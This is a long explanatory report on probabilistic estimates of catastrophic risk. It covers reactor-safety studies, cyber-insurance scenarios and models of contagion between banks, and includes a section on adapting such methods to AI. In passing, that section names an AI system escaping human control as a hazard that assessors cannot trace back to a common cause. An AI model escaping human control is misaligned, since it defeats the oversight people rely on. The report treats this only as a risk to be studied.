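| 3,300 (the largest value reported) | about 1 in 1 billion |

The 1957 study's worst case had a death toll similar to the 1975 study's, but experts polled at the time thought it was about a thousand times as likely as the 1975 study estimated. The executive summary compared the new figures with everyday dangers and concluded that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor. It put the uncertainty in the accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

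These comparisons left out cancer deaths that would come years later. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the study predicted about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. That would be about 5,000 cancers over 30 years, but the table implies fewer than ten early deaths at the same probability. A government comparing reactors with dam failures would therefore rank reactors much lower if it counted only early deaths than if it also counted cancers.

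### The Lewis review

The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff broadly accepted the results. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing found some of the consequence calculations optimistic but agreed that the risk was very low. Outside critics were less satisfied, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a seven-member review group, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included critics and defenders of the study.

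Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the study's method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. But they were certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, and they could not tell whether its core-melt probability was too high or too low because they had no way to weigh its errors against each other. The study probably raised the estimate by giving operators no credit for improvising, as they had at Browns Ferry, and by often using regulators' cautious assumptions. Other problems probably lowered it, especially the treatment of common-cause failures and the possibility of missing accident sequences. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right and that nobody could measure whether they were.

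One member, Frank von Hippel, also doubted that the method could show with high confidence that the core-melt rate was well below the limit set by experience. The largest American reactors had by then run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt, which rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one melt per 100 reactor-years. The study's much lower estimate of one per 20,000 reactor-years therefore depended on the risk model.

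The reviewers also found the study's calculations so hard to follow that outside experts struggled to check them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledged the finding that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some cogent criticisms. In January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the NRC as saying that it "does not regard as reliable the Reactor Safety Study's numerical estimate" of overall risk. The NRC did not reject the study's method, probabilistic risk assessment, which now plays a major role in its regulation.

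The nuclear industry disputed the review's criticism of the uncertainty ranges. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) cites a finding by the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, that the study had perhaps understated its error bounds but not necessarily "greatly". But Science Applications, Inc., a contractor that had helped to quantify the study's event and fault trees, argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13 and that the mean estimate was most likely 12 times too high. In 1982 the same company concluded from operating records that WASH-1400's estimates had been too low. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, replied that the new figures were about 30 times too high.

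### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, about two months after the NRC's statement, the pumps that supplied water to a reactor's steam generators failed at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened and stuck, leaving a small gap through which cooling water drained. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

WASH-1400 had identified each part of this sequence as important: disturbances that force a shutdown, small losses of coolant and human error. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC gave these too little priority in both its research and its regulation. WASH-1400 had also predicted that most core melts would cause no early deaths, and Three Mile Island caused none.

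The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 did not confirm the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of a core melt by then was less than 2%. At one per 4,000, the top of the study's range, it was about 8%. The accident was therefore nearly five times as likely at the higher rate, although one event is too little evidence to determine which rate is correct. The accident also contradicted the study's prediction that the containment would ultimately fail after a core melt, since the molten fuel stayed inside the steel reactor vessel.

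The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry, argues that later plant risk assessments still assume far fewer mistakes than workers have made in practice.

### Counting melted cores

Power reactors worldwide have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, we would expect one core melt in that time. Three major accidents have destroyed five cores: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

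| What is counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Major accidents | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Cores destroyed in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same cores plus four partial melts at smaller or early reactors | 9 | 1 in 2,200 |

The last row adds Fermi 1 near Detroit (1966), Lucens in Switzerland (1969) and Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980). Defenders of modern reactors would leave these out because their designs were so different. Some would also leave out Chernobyl, a Soviet design that WASH-1400 did not cover. Excluding every design the study did not cover removes one of the three accidents but also perhaps a quarter of the total operating years, so the accident rate hardly changes.

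Fukushima can count as one accident or three, depending on the question. If the true rate were one in 20,000 and accidents were independent, the chance of three or more by now (counting Fukushima once) would be about 8%, and the chance of five or more (counting it three times) would be 0.4%. But one tsunami cut off the power that all three Fukushima cores needed for cooling, so counting their meltdowns as independent evidence makes the study look worse than it should. All three still count when estimating how often a given reactor will melt.

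All three rates in the table are above the study's best estimate, and the first two are within its factor-of-five range. The company's correction, which divides the study's rate by 12, fits the record much less well. It gives a rate of about one in 240,000 per reactor-year, and at that rate the chance of three independent accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be about one in 10,000. However, the world's reactors have differed in design, age and regulation, so the record can't be used to infer the rate for any particular plant. Rasmussen's team warned against applying its results beyond 100 reactors and about five years, because it expected safety to improve.

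In 1990 the NRC published new estimates for five American plants, including the two studied in WASH-1400. It estimated the chance of core damage from failures inside the plant at about one in 25,000 per reactor-year at Surry and one in 220,000 at Peach Bottom. No operating record could confirm the second figure, because a thousand identical reactors would average fewer than one such accident every 200 years.

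### Did the study rank risks better than it measured them?

Lewis and colleagues praised WASH-1400 for showing which accident sequences mattered most, and recommended that the NRC use this information to set its priorities. For example, in the pressurised-water reactor it studied, WASH-1400 found that the largest contributor to core melts involved a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. By 1978 the problem had been addressed in the affected reactors, and that repair was worth making whether the total chance of a core melt was one in 20,000 or one in 2,000.

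A ranking of accident sequences can be right even when the total is wrong, because some errors affect every sequence equally. If all pump failure rates are three times too low, correcting them triples the probability of each sequence that depends on one pump failure, so those sequences stay in the same order. But the probability of a sequence that needs two independent pump failures rises by a factor of nine, which can change its place in the ranking.

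The study ranked fires and earthquakes much less well, judging that they contributed negligibly to the total. Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced, and the 1990 estimates support their doubts. At Peach Bottom, fires alone would damage the core about once in 50,000 reactor-years, more than four times as often as failures inside the plant. The estimate for earthquakes was either once in 13,000 reactor-years, which made them the largest of the three risks, or once in 320,000, which made them the smallest, depending on which of two assessments of ground shaking the analysts used.

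WASH-1400 also treated tsunamis as a negligible risk because coastal plants had to be designed for the largest waves. The accident at Fukushima, in Japan, does not directly refute this judgment about American sites, but it shows that a tsunami can cause a serious accident when a plant is designed for too small a wave.

The claim holds fairly well for breakdowns inside the plant, where engineers had similar component data for every sequence. It fails when those breakdowns are ranked against fires and earthquakes, because the data on these were much weaker and one fire or earthquake could disable several safeguards at once.

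### Adapting the method to AI

Reactor engineers can list the parts of a cooling system and the ways each can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for the most capable AI systems, which have general-purpose abilities and operate in open-ended environments. An AI failure can also be harder to notice than a failed pump, because the system may still give an answer that looks correct. Pumps build up a failure record over decades of service, but developers replace AI models within months, and a failure rate measured on one model may not hold for the next.

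WASH-1400 also could not fully cover sabotage, because the team found no convincing way to estimate its probability. Attackers look for the weakest safeguard and try again when they fail, so an average failure rate is a poor guide to their chances of success. Much of the concern about AI is about deliberate misuse by attackers like these.

Fault trees are more useful for the safeguards around an AI system, such as content filters, monitoring software and human approval, because developers can list and test these. Developers would have to pay close attention to failures with a common cause. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests, but both rely on the same AI model and half of their misses coincide. Together they miss about 0.5% of dangerous requests, fifty times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently. SaferAI, a research organisation, has broken AI-assisted cyberattacks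 into steps and estimated a probability for each.

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues have proposed a broader adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment to AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its "affordances" (the tools and access it has), and the areas of life it could affect. They consider harm from competence as well as incompetence. For example, a system that is good at finding software flaws could help a thief break into bank accounts, and one that is bad at it could approve unsafe code. Assessors then trace pathways forwards from the system to the harm and backwards from the harm, much as reactor engineers use the two kinds of tree.

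The framework places risks in bands instead of calculating a single probability from failure records, and assessors must write down their assumptions and uncertainties. Bands represent such thin evidence better than a precise figure would, but they make rankings less precise. If each band of likelihood and each band of harm spans a factor of ten, two risks in the same pair of bands can differ a hundredfold in expected loss. Jackson and colleagues call the approach robust and defensible, but Wisakanto co-wrote their paper, and they cite no comparison of the framework's estimates with later incidents.

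Touzet and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry combines probabilities with fixed safety requirements, and they recommend the same for AI. But they concede that developers cannot yet give firm guarantees about systems whose internal workings they do not understand.

The list of four feature groups should lead assessors to hazards they would otherwise overlook, but they cannot use it to confirm that they have found all the important ones. Lewis and colleagues considered completeness impossible even for a reactor, where the search was much easier because a large release requires melted fuel. Rasmussen's team could therefore concentrate on the ways fuel can melt. Assessors of AI risks cannot narrow their search this way, because a fraud, a cyberattack and an AI system that escapes human control have no such step in common.

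## Cyber catastrophes: scenarios and loss models with little loss history

Cyber insurers have less evidence than hurricane modellers or reactor engineers. Useful records cover only a few decades, attackers keep changing their methods, and companies often don't disclose their losses from hacking. *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) lists 28 major cyber events from 2000 to 2013 but omits their costs, because published estimates for the same event differed by orders of magnitude.

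The paper came from researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, which writes disaster scenarios for insurers, companies and governments. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where insurers cover large and unusual risks, has also published scenarios with the centre. Each scenario describes one disaster in detail and estimates its cost. Commercial modelling firms instead sell libraries of simulated events, much like the event sets for hurricanes.

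### Choosing the threat and writing the story

The Cambridge team chose the slow corruption of business data as its scenario after a workshop of computer security specialists in July 2013 and another nine months of narrowing down the candidates. It wanted an event that would cause serious losses at many organisations at once, so it compared the candidates by how many companies each would hit and how much each company would lose. Sabotage like Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed 1,000 Iranian nuclear centrifuges, would do great damage to very few victims. The team thought an attack through a flaw in Microsoft Windows would reach many companies but cost them little, because most IT departments knew how to deal with one.

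The fictional Sybil Corporation has about half the world market for relational databases and 300,000 business customers. A mathematician who works there turns against global capitalism and alters the code so that some results are up to 10% too high or too low. The error appears only when an input matches the last three digits of the computer's serial number. When a user reports a wrong result, support staff repeat the calculation on another machine, get the right answer and blame the hardware.

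Customers install the altered code as part of a routine upgrade. Over the next 15 months, factories make faulty parts, traders lose money on mispriced deals, and the errors spread into the backups, but nobody connects these problems. Sybil then finds the fault and removes it, but it can't repair its customers' data. Companies no longer know which of their records to trust, and managers, investors and consumers lose confidence in computers generally, which the team calls an "information malaise".

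Ruffle and colleagues divide the story into seven phases, from the employee's preparations to the aftermath, and base many of the fictional losses on real ones. For example, a fund manager in the story loses £440 million in 45 minutes. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012, also in 45 minutes, because of a mistake in its trading software. Precedents like this make each loss believable on its own, but they don't show that thousands of companies could suffer such losses in the same year.

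### From revenue at risk to GDP at risk

To estimate the damage, the team took 600 large companies that together represent about a quarter of the world economy. For each of roughly 150 industries, it used real vendors' marketing data to estimate the share of companies that would use Sybil's database. It then used its own judgment to score how much a company in that industry depends on the database, from 1 to 10. Mining companies score 1 because they can keep digging without it. Drug companies score 9 because they use databases to run clinical trials. The team combined the share and the score, then multiplied the result by each company's revenue to get its "revenue at risk".

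A weak point of the calculation is that it treats the scores as quantities. A 2 means that a company uses the database for minor administrative tasks, and a 6 means that its sales, marketing and billing depend on it. Those descriptions give no reason to think a 6 is three times as costly as a 2.

The team used revenue at risk, along with a similar score for government spending, to decide which countries would suffer more than average, not to estimate the total cost of the disaster. For that, it designed three shocks to an imaginary average economy: slower productivity growth while the errors build up, lower share prices as investors lose confidence, and lower consumer spending once the news is out. It adjusted the shocks for each country and entered them into a model of the world economy built by Oxford Economics, a forecasting company.

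The economic model projects world output with and without the shocks. The difference, added up over five years from the first shock, is the "GDP at risk". If the world would have produced $60 trillion in a given year and the shocks reduce that to $59 trillion, the year adds $1 trillion to the total. The team ran four variants:

| Variant | Size of shocks | Time before discovery | Length of recession | GDP at risk |
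|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Standard | 15 months | 6 months | $4.5 trillion |
| S2 | 1.5 times standard | 15 months | 9 months | $7.4 trillion |
| S3 | 1.75 times standard | 15 months | 9 months | $8.8 trillion |
| X1 | 1.75 times standard | 24 months | 12 months | $15.0 trillion |

On the same measure, the team puts the financial crisis of 2007–2008 at $20 trillion.

The differences between the variants are more useful for setting priorities than the totals. Making the shocks 75% larger adds $4.3 trillion to the estimated loss, and leaving those larger shocks undiscovered for another nine months adds $6.2 trillion more. Anyone who accepts the model therefore has a reason to spend money on finding faults sooner. Ruffle and colleagues recommend that companies investigate unexplained errors and keep a second database from another vendor to compare with the first.

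The totals depend heavily on shocks that the team designed rather than measured. The economic model adds uncertainty because its builders calibrated it on ordinary conditions, and the team acknowledges pushing it beyond them. An error in the model could also change the estimated cost of each extra month of delay.

Insurers can also use the scenario to plan for higher claims and lower investment returns together, rather than separately. Ruffle and colleagues expect claims to increase most on policies that cover company directors, general liability, product recalls and unpaid trade debts, which insurers may not count as cyber insurance. They also estimate that a typical insurer's investments would earn cumulative returns 3% to 8% lower over the longer term.

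### The one-in-a-hundred benchmark

Ruffle and colleagues give the scenario a 1% chance of happening in any year. They started from this figure, which the centre uses for all its scenarios, and looked for a cyberattack of matching severity, rather than deriving the figure from a study of the Sybil attack. They ranked attacks on a five-point scale and judged that level 4, typically the work of an intelligence agency or a very capable criminal organisation, was about right. However, their scale lists malicious insiders at level 3, and the Sybil attacker is one employee working alone.

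The team says the 1% came from expert elicitation and was "not rigorously determined". It also gives only one probability for a scenario with four variants. Even if 1% is correct, the expected loss could range from $45 billion (1% of $4.5 trillion) to $150 billion (1% of $15 trillion) a year.

With a shared benchmark for likelihood, a pandemic and a cyberattack that were equally likely could be ranked by their cost alone. This requires a 1-in-100-year cyberattack to be as rare as a 1-in-100-year storm, which nobody can check because, as the team concedes, historical statistics are of little value for cyberattacks.

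### Lloyd's attack on the payments system

The Cambridge centre later worked with Lloyd's on a series of nine systemic-risk scenarios. Lloyd's *Building global resilience against systemic risk* describes estimates for 107 countries at three levels of severity. CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack* describes the second scenario, a technology scenario published in October 2023, in which hackers attack several financial services organisations at once. Lloyd's (2023) estimates that disruption to a major payments system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States.

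The $3.5 trillion is an average of the three levels' losses, weighted by their probabilities. The mildest level costs $2.2 trillion and has a probability of 3.32%, the middle one has a probability of 0.50%, and the worst costs $16 trillion and has a probability of 0.12%. Together they give an expected loss of $140 billion. The mildest level accounts for about $73 billion of this, more than half, and the worst for about $19 billion.

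These probabilities look more precise than the Cambridge team's 1%, but Lloyd's explains them only as "based on several risk factors". Its guide to the research defines the terms and describes the economic calculation but doesn't show how the risk factors were converted into percentages.

The period the probabilities cover is also unclear. Lloyd's presents 3.32% as the chance of the mildest attack within five years, but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event, which would mean a chance of 3.3% every year. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* repeats both figures. If 3.32% is a yearly chance, the chance over five years is about 16% and the expected loss is $140 billion a year. If it covers all five years, the attack happens about once in 150 years and the expected loss is about $28 billion a year. The guide defines probability over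 five years but describes the expected loss as an "average annual loss".

This fivefold difference matters when comparing the scenario with another organisation's yearly estimate, but matters less when comparing scenarios within the series, provided Lloyd's used the same convention throughout. Insurance Post's *Lloyd's predicts potential $2.4trn extreme space weather loss* describes a later scenario in the series, in which a solar storm costs $2.4 trillion over five years, with a range of $1.2 trillion to $9.1 trillion. The payments attack would cost more if it happened, but the solar storm would still be the larger risk if it were at least one and a half times as likely.

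### From one scenario to thousands

GDP at risk does not measure how much an insurer's own customers will claim. In 2019 Lloyd's and the insurance broker Aon described a hypothetical attack called Bashe, in which malware spreads by email. They estimated economic damage of $85 billion to $193 billion and insurance claims of $10 billion to $27 billion, as Insurance Journal reported. The higher claims figure is about three times Lloyd's figure for worldwide cyber insurance premiums in 2022. How much any one insurer would pay depends on which companies it covers and the terms of their policies.

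Commercial cyber models calculate this company by company. RMS built one using the Cambridge centre's scenarios and threat categories, according to a case study in REF 2021, the national assessment of research at British universities. Like hurricane models, cyber models produce an exceedance curve. They derive it from thousands of simulated events, such as cloud outages and self-spreading malware. For each event, the model estimates which customers would be disrupted, for how long, and what the insurer would pay.

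It is harder to identify which of an insurer's customers a faulty software upgrade would harm than which ones a hurricane would. A hurricane damages buildings near each other, and the insurer can look up their addresses. Companies that installed the same software can be anywhere, so the modeller needs to know which suppliers each customer relies on. Customers may often not know this themselves, because their suppliers rely on other suppliers.

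### When many policies depend on one supplier

Insurers call the build-up of losses from a shared cause "accumulation". Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 2% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the total averages $20 million a year and passes $32 million in only about one year in 200. Now suppose half the customers use the same cloud provider, and once in 100 years it has an outage long enough that all of them make a claim. The average rises to $25 million, while the 1-in-200-year loss rises to more than $500 million.

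An insurer can spread its hurricane risk by covering houses on different coasts, but covering companies in different countries spreads cyber risk much less if they all use the same cloud provider. Three providers controlled 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024, according to a study by the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics reported in El Español's *La IA o los desastres naturales multiplican los riesgos económicos* (2026). Three companies processed 97% of credit card transactions. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre, which assesses the cost of cyber events, has warned that a UK cloud outage could cost up to £1.7 billion. Insurance Day's *UK cloud service outage event loss could reach £1.7bn* attributes this exposure to a small number of "critical aggregation points".

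A company can lose income because its supplier fails, even if nobody attacks the company. Insurers call this contingent business interruption, and their policies cover it on very different terms. Moneycab's *Beazley, Gallagher Re und Munich Re erweitern Modell zur Bewertung von Cyberrisiken* describes a malware model that three insurance firms released in 2024 and have since extended to include these losses, taking account of supply chains and policy wording. The firms make their results freely available, and users can enter their own assumptions, so an insurer can see which ones drive its losses.

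Two vendors can agree about the damage from an event and still give an insurer very different results. In the example above, suppose a second vendor estimates that the long cloud outage happens once in 400 years rather than once in 100. The insurer's average loss falls only from $25 million to about $21 million, but its 1-in-200-year loss falls from more than $500 million to less than $35 million, because the outage is now too rare to determine that figure.

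Companies have been renting cloud computing on a large scale for only about 20 years, so past experience can't settle the disagreement, just as it can't for the rarest hurricanes. An insurer that must hold enough money to cover a 1-in-200-year loss would therefore choose between two very different reserves based mostly on the vendors' judgement.

### Three real failures

In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid malware called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread by itself through Windows networks to companies around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The Cambridge team had foreseen that a trusted upgrade could carry an attack past a company's defences, but had wrongly expected an attack through Windows to cost each victim little. The drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers.

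Merck made that claim under its property insurance, and the insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. A model that covered only cyber policies would have left out the claim, much as some hurricane models left out the flood in New Orleans.

In July 2024, CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending out a faulty update to its security software. Parametrix, a firm that analyses cloud and cyber losses for insurers, estimated that the largest American companies, not counting Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Like the Sybil failure, this one began with a trusted supplier's update. But the computers crashed at once and CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under two hours, whereas Sybil's customers go on corrupting their data for 15 months. The outage is therefore consistent with the view that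 quick detection limits the damage, but it is little help in estimating what slow corruption would cost.

In October 2025 a fault at an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre region in Virginia disrupted websites and apps for most of a day. CyberCube, a cyber modelling firm, first estimated that insurers would pay between $38 million and $581 million. The top of the range was 15 times the bottom, even though the length of the outage was already known. Policy terms explain part of such a spread. If a policy covers only income lost after the first eight hours, it covers seven hours of a 15-hour outage but only two hours of a 10-hour outage.

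*Cyber catastrophe modeling for DyGIST*, by Lister, Lawrence and Ali, explains how Moody's, which sells the RMS models, used existing scenarios for the AWS outage instead of simulating it from scratch. Its staff chose similar events from their catalogue, gave each a weight, and let insurers run them against their own policies. This helps an insurer estimate its claims quickly, but it is not backtesting, which would require the modellers to compare the result with what insurers eventually paid. The figures from Parametrix and CyberCube are also estimates rather than totals of paid claims.

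All three failures were also far smaller than the scenarios. The mildest variant of the Sybil scenario costs 450 times as much as the White House's figure for NotPetya, although the Sybil figure, GDP at risk, includes five years of lost output and the White House figure does not. Better claims data from failures like these would improve estimates of what an outage costs a typical customer, but would help much less in estimating how often events hundreds of times larger happen.

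### The UK stress test of May 2026

Britain's insurance regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), began its first "dynamic" stress test for general insurers on 5 May 2026, according to *Big Interview* (Hughes, 2026). *Are you ready to be stress tested by the PRA?* (Hughes, 2026) describes how the PRA released news of imaginary disasters over three weeks and insurers had to respond in real time, instead of getting a finished scenario and months to study it.

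Lister's *PRA DyGIST stress test update* lists five scenarios: a fall in financial markets, an earthquake and tsunami in the Pacific Northwest, an Atlantic hurricane, a British windstorm, and a supply-chain cyberattack that stopped manufacturers from working. Insurers had to work out what they would lose and whether they could pay. They did not have to estimate how likely the events were, because the PRA chose them.

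The cyberattack took longer to specify than the natural disasters. The earthquake closely matched an existing Lloyd's scenario, so Moody's could reuse its guidance. For the hurricane, Moody's picked ten simulated storms that fitted the reported loss and damage area. Near the end of the second week, the cyberattack was the only scenario on which the PRA was still expected to release information, and Moody's was checking whether the latest details meant it should change the events it had already chosen.

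The PRA published its stress test results in November 2026, and Lloyd's (2026) welcomed them as evidence of its market's resilience. Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reports that the PRA tested 25 major insurers and the sector kept the capital it needed, but relied heavily on reinsurance and support from parent companies. Reinsurance is less dependable against accumulation than against large losses at a single insurer, because a supplier's failure could lead many insurers to claim on the same reinsurers at once.

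*Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the regulator flagged weaknesses in insurers' cyber data. These weaknesses make the reassuring result on capital harder to rely on for cyber risk. An insurer that doesn't know which customers use a failed supplier may calculate that it can pay every claim only because it has left some claims out.

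## Bank failures and cascading crises: how losses spread

A reinsurer that cannot pay in full passes part of its loss to the insurers it covers, and some of them may then be unable to pay their own customers. Banks are similarly exposed to one another because they lend to each other. When the debts are known, economists can calculate exactly how far a loss will spread. Researchers have since applied the same logic to AI in finance and to the collapse of whole societies, with much less data at each step.

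### Following an unpaid debt

In 2001 Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published what became the standard model of how much banks pay each other when some cannot pay in full. Suppose bank A owes bank B $100 million, and B owes bank C $90 million. A has $100 million in assets, just enough to pay B. B has $20 million in assets besides what A owes it.

Now A's assets fall to $40 million. A pays B $40 million, which gives B $60 million in total. B pays all of it to C, and C is $30 million short.

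*Rethinking Financial Contagion* (2016) lists the three accounting rules behind this result. A bank never pays more than it has (limited liability). Its owners receive nothing until its creditors have been paid in full (absolute priority). Creditors share what the bank has in proportion to their claims. If B had also owed $30 million to a fourth bank, C would have received three quarters of B's $60 million.

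Before the fall, B had $120 million to cover debts of $90 million, so its owners had a cushion of $30 million. They lose all of it, and C loses another $30 million. Together they lose $60 million, exactly what A lost. In this model, a chain of debts determines who bears a loss but doesn't increase it.

Banks often owe each other in circles, so what one bank can pay may depend on what another pays. Eisenberg and Noe's method starts by assuming that every bank pays in full. It then treats the banks that could not do so as in default, recalculates everyone's payments, and repeats until there are no new defaults. This takes at most as many rounds as there are banks. *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) explains that the method finds the greatest payments the system can support, which leave every bank as well off as possible.

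*Banks as Tanks* (2017) compares banks to tanks of water joined by pipes. It shows that if each bank repays its debts as fast as it can, the banks end up making the same payments this calculation gives, without anyone having to carry it out.

Bankruptcy makes the loss grow as it passes along the chain, because legal fees and hurried sales use up part of each failed bank's assets. If each failed bank lost a fifth of its assets this way, A would pay $32 million, B would pay about $42 million, and C would be $48 million short instead of $30 million.

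With bankruptcy costs there may also be more than one answer, as *Contagion in financial systems* (2017) notes in describing work by Rogers and Veraart. Imagine two banks that owe each other $100 million and have $10 million each in cash. If both pay in full, each has $110 million and can afford to. But suppose bankruptcy destroys half of a failed bank's assets. If each bank receives only $10 million from the other, it has $20 million, fails, and pays out $10 million, which is what the other bank expected. Both outcomes satisfy the rules, and the list of debts cannot tell a supervisor which one will happen. (These two banks could escape the problem by cancelling their debts, but a long circle of banks would find that harder to arrange.)

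Spreading loans across more banks can prevent failures or cause more of them, depending on the size of the loss. Suppose a failed bank leaves $60 million unpaid and each of its creditors can absorb $30 million. A single creditor would fail, while ten creditors would lose $6 million each and survive. If the failed bank instead left $400 million unpaid, ten creditors would lose $40 million each and all fail. A single creditor that owed money only to its depositors would fail alone, although its depositors would lose heavily. *Contagion in financial systems* cites research finding that highly diversified networks withstand small shocks better than sparse networks do, but are more vulnerable to large ones.

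All these calculations require a complete list of who owes what to whom. *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019) calls this a strong assumption. A supervisor who knew that B had lent $100 million, but not to whom, could not tell whether A's losses would reach B.

### Distress before default

In Eisenberg and Noe's model, a bank that can still pay its debts does no harm to its lenders. In practice, lenders worry well before a borrower defaults, and may mark down its debt or refuse to lend it more. DebtRank, a method that Stefano Battiston and colleagues introduced in 2012, accounts for this distress before default. In a later version, when a borrower's equity falls, each lender reduces the value of its loan by the same percentage.

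Suppose A starts with $150 million instead of $100 million, so its owners have a stake of $50 million. A then loses $10 million. It can still pay B in full, so in Eisenberg and Noe's model the loss spreads no further. Under DebtRank, A's owners have lost 20% of their stake, so B marks down its $100 million loan by $20 million. This uses up two thirds of B's $30 million cushion, so C marks down its $90 million loan by $60 million. The $10 million loss has led to $80 million of write-downs without anyone missing a payment.

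DebtRank can therefore identify a bank whose troubles would alarm many others, even if it is unlikely to default. But the damage it estimates depends on the write-down rule. If lenders wrote down their loans by only half as much for the same loss of equity, C's write-down would be $15 million instead of $60 million. A supervisor would need evidence of how lenders actually react before using the total to decide how much money banks should hold in reserve.

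### Using share prices instead

Two popular measures, SRISK and CoVaR, use share prices to estimate which banks matter most in a crisis. They do so because share prices are public, while only supervisors can see most of a bank's loans to other banks.

SRISK estimates how much capital a bank would lack if the whole market fell sharply. Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues (2018), in *Back to the Future*, write the formula as:

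SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × market value of shares × (1 − expected fall in the shares)

A bank's SRISK is the amount of capital it would be short of in a crisis, defined here as a market fall of more than 10%. The calculation assumes that a prudent bank would hold a share k of its assets as capital, set here at 20%. Take a bank with $900 million of debt and shares worth $250 million. It needs $230 million of capital (20% of $1,150 million), so it has $20 million to spare. If its shares lost 30% in a crisis, they would be worth $175 million, but the bank would need $215 million (20% of $1,075 million), so its SRISK is $40 million.

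CoVaR builds on value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small probability, such as 5%. Analysts estimate the whole financial system's value at risk when a particular bank is in its normal state and again when that bank is in distress. The difference between the two estimates is the bank's ΔCoVaR, which analysts use to rank banks. For example, if the system's value at risk rises from a 4% loss to a 9% loss when the bank is in distress, its ΔCoVaR is five percentage points.

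Neither measure shows how the losses spread. Shares in two banks that own the same kind of mortgages may fall together even if neither bank owes the other anything. Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2025) concede in *Systemic Risk Measures* that separating shared risk from contagion is "a tall order". Supervisors need to distinguish the two when choosing a remedy, because limits on lending between banks would not reduce their shared exposure to mortgages.

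Brownlees and colleagues tested both measures on New York banks during eight panics between 1873 and 1933. Depositors had no federal insurance then, so they withdrew their money from banks they thought would fail. The researchers could therefore compare each bank's score before a panic with the deposits it then lost.

The rankings did fairly well. In six of the eight panics, banks that scored worse on CoVaR and SRISK lost significantly more deposits, and the measures added information to simpler ones up to six months ahead. The two performed similarly. But a bank's size alone correlated with deposit losses about as well as either measure, although both still added information once the researchers controlled for size. The measures also had little or no predictive power when the economy was growing, which is when supervisors would have the most time to act.

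The measures were much weaker as warnings of a crisis. Brownlees and colleagues used the sum of all the banks' scores to try to predict falls in total deposits one to three months ahead. They found some statistical evidence that this worked, but called it "rather weak". SRISK also gave biased estimates of how much capital banks would lack in every panic except the Great Depression. The researchers point out that the estimate depends on how far the analyst assumes the market will fall, so it should be accurate only if the market falls that far.

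Acharya and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about rankings after running nearly 500 regressions on data from 1895 to 2023. The measures helped predict which institutions would suffer most in a period of stress, including which banks would fail. They worked better in severe episodes, and best when combined with figures from banks' accounts. The researchers did not test whether the measures could predict when stress would begin.

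In both studies, researchers tested measures they had helped invent. Christian Brownlees devised the version of SRISK he tested with Robert Engle, and Viral Acharya and Markus Brunnermeier helped create the measures in the later study. That is a reason to want independent tests, although the researchers published unfavourable results as well as favourable ones. For now, the evidence supports using such measures to decide which banks to examine first, but gives much less support for using them to decide when to act or how much capital the system needs.

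### AI as a shared supplier and a shared habit

Models based on networks of debts leave out some of the ways AI could spread losses. If a hundred banks use the same faulty AI model, they may all lose money on the same day even if they owe one another nothing. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) make this point about stress tests built on lending between banks in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. Their report appeared in a series from the Advisory Scientific Committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system, but they state that the views are their own.

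Cecchetti and colleagues consider 11 existing features of AI and ask which of them could worsen each of five known sources of financial crisis:

- a bank's need to repay depositors faster than it can sell its assets
- common exposures
- links between institutions
- reliance on services with few substitutes
- borrowing that magnifies booms and busts

Thousands of companies use AI from a very small number of providers, and a customer may find it expensive to switch when one of them fails. The insurance industry has the same problem with cloud companies. In finance, however, an outage could add to losses already moving through a chain of debts. Suppose an outage costs A, B and C $15 million each just after A's assets have fallen to $40 million. A now pays B $25 million, and B pays C $30 million. C receives $60 million less than it is owed and also loses $15 million from the outage, so its total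 loss rises from $30 million to $75 million.

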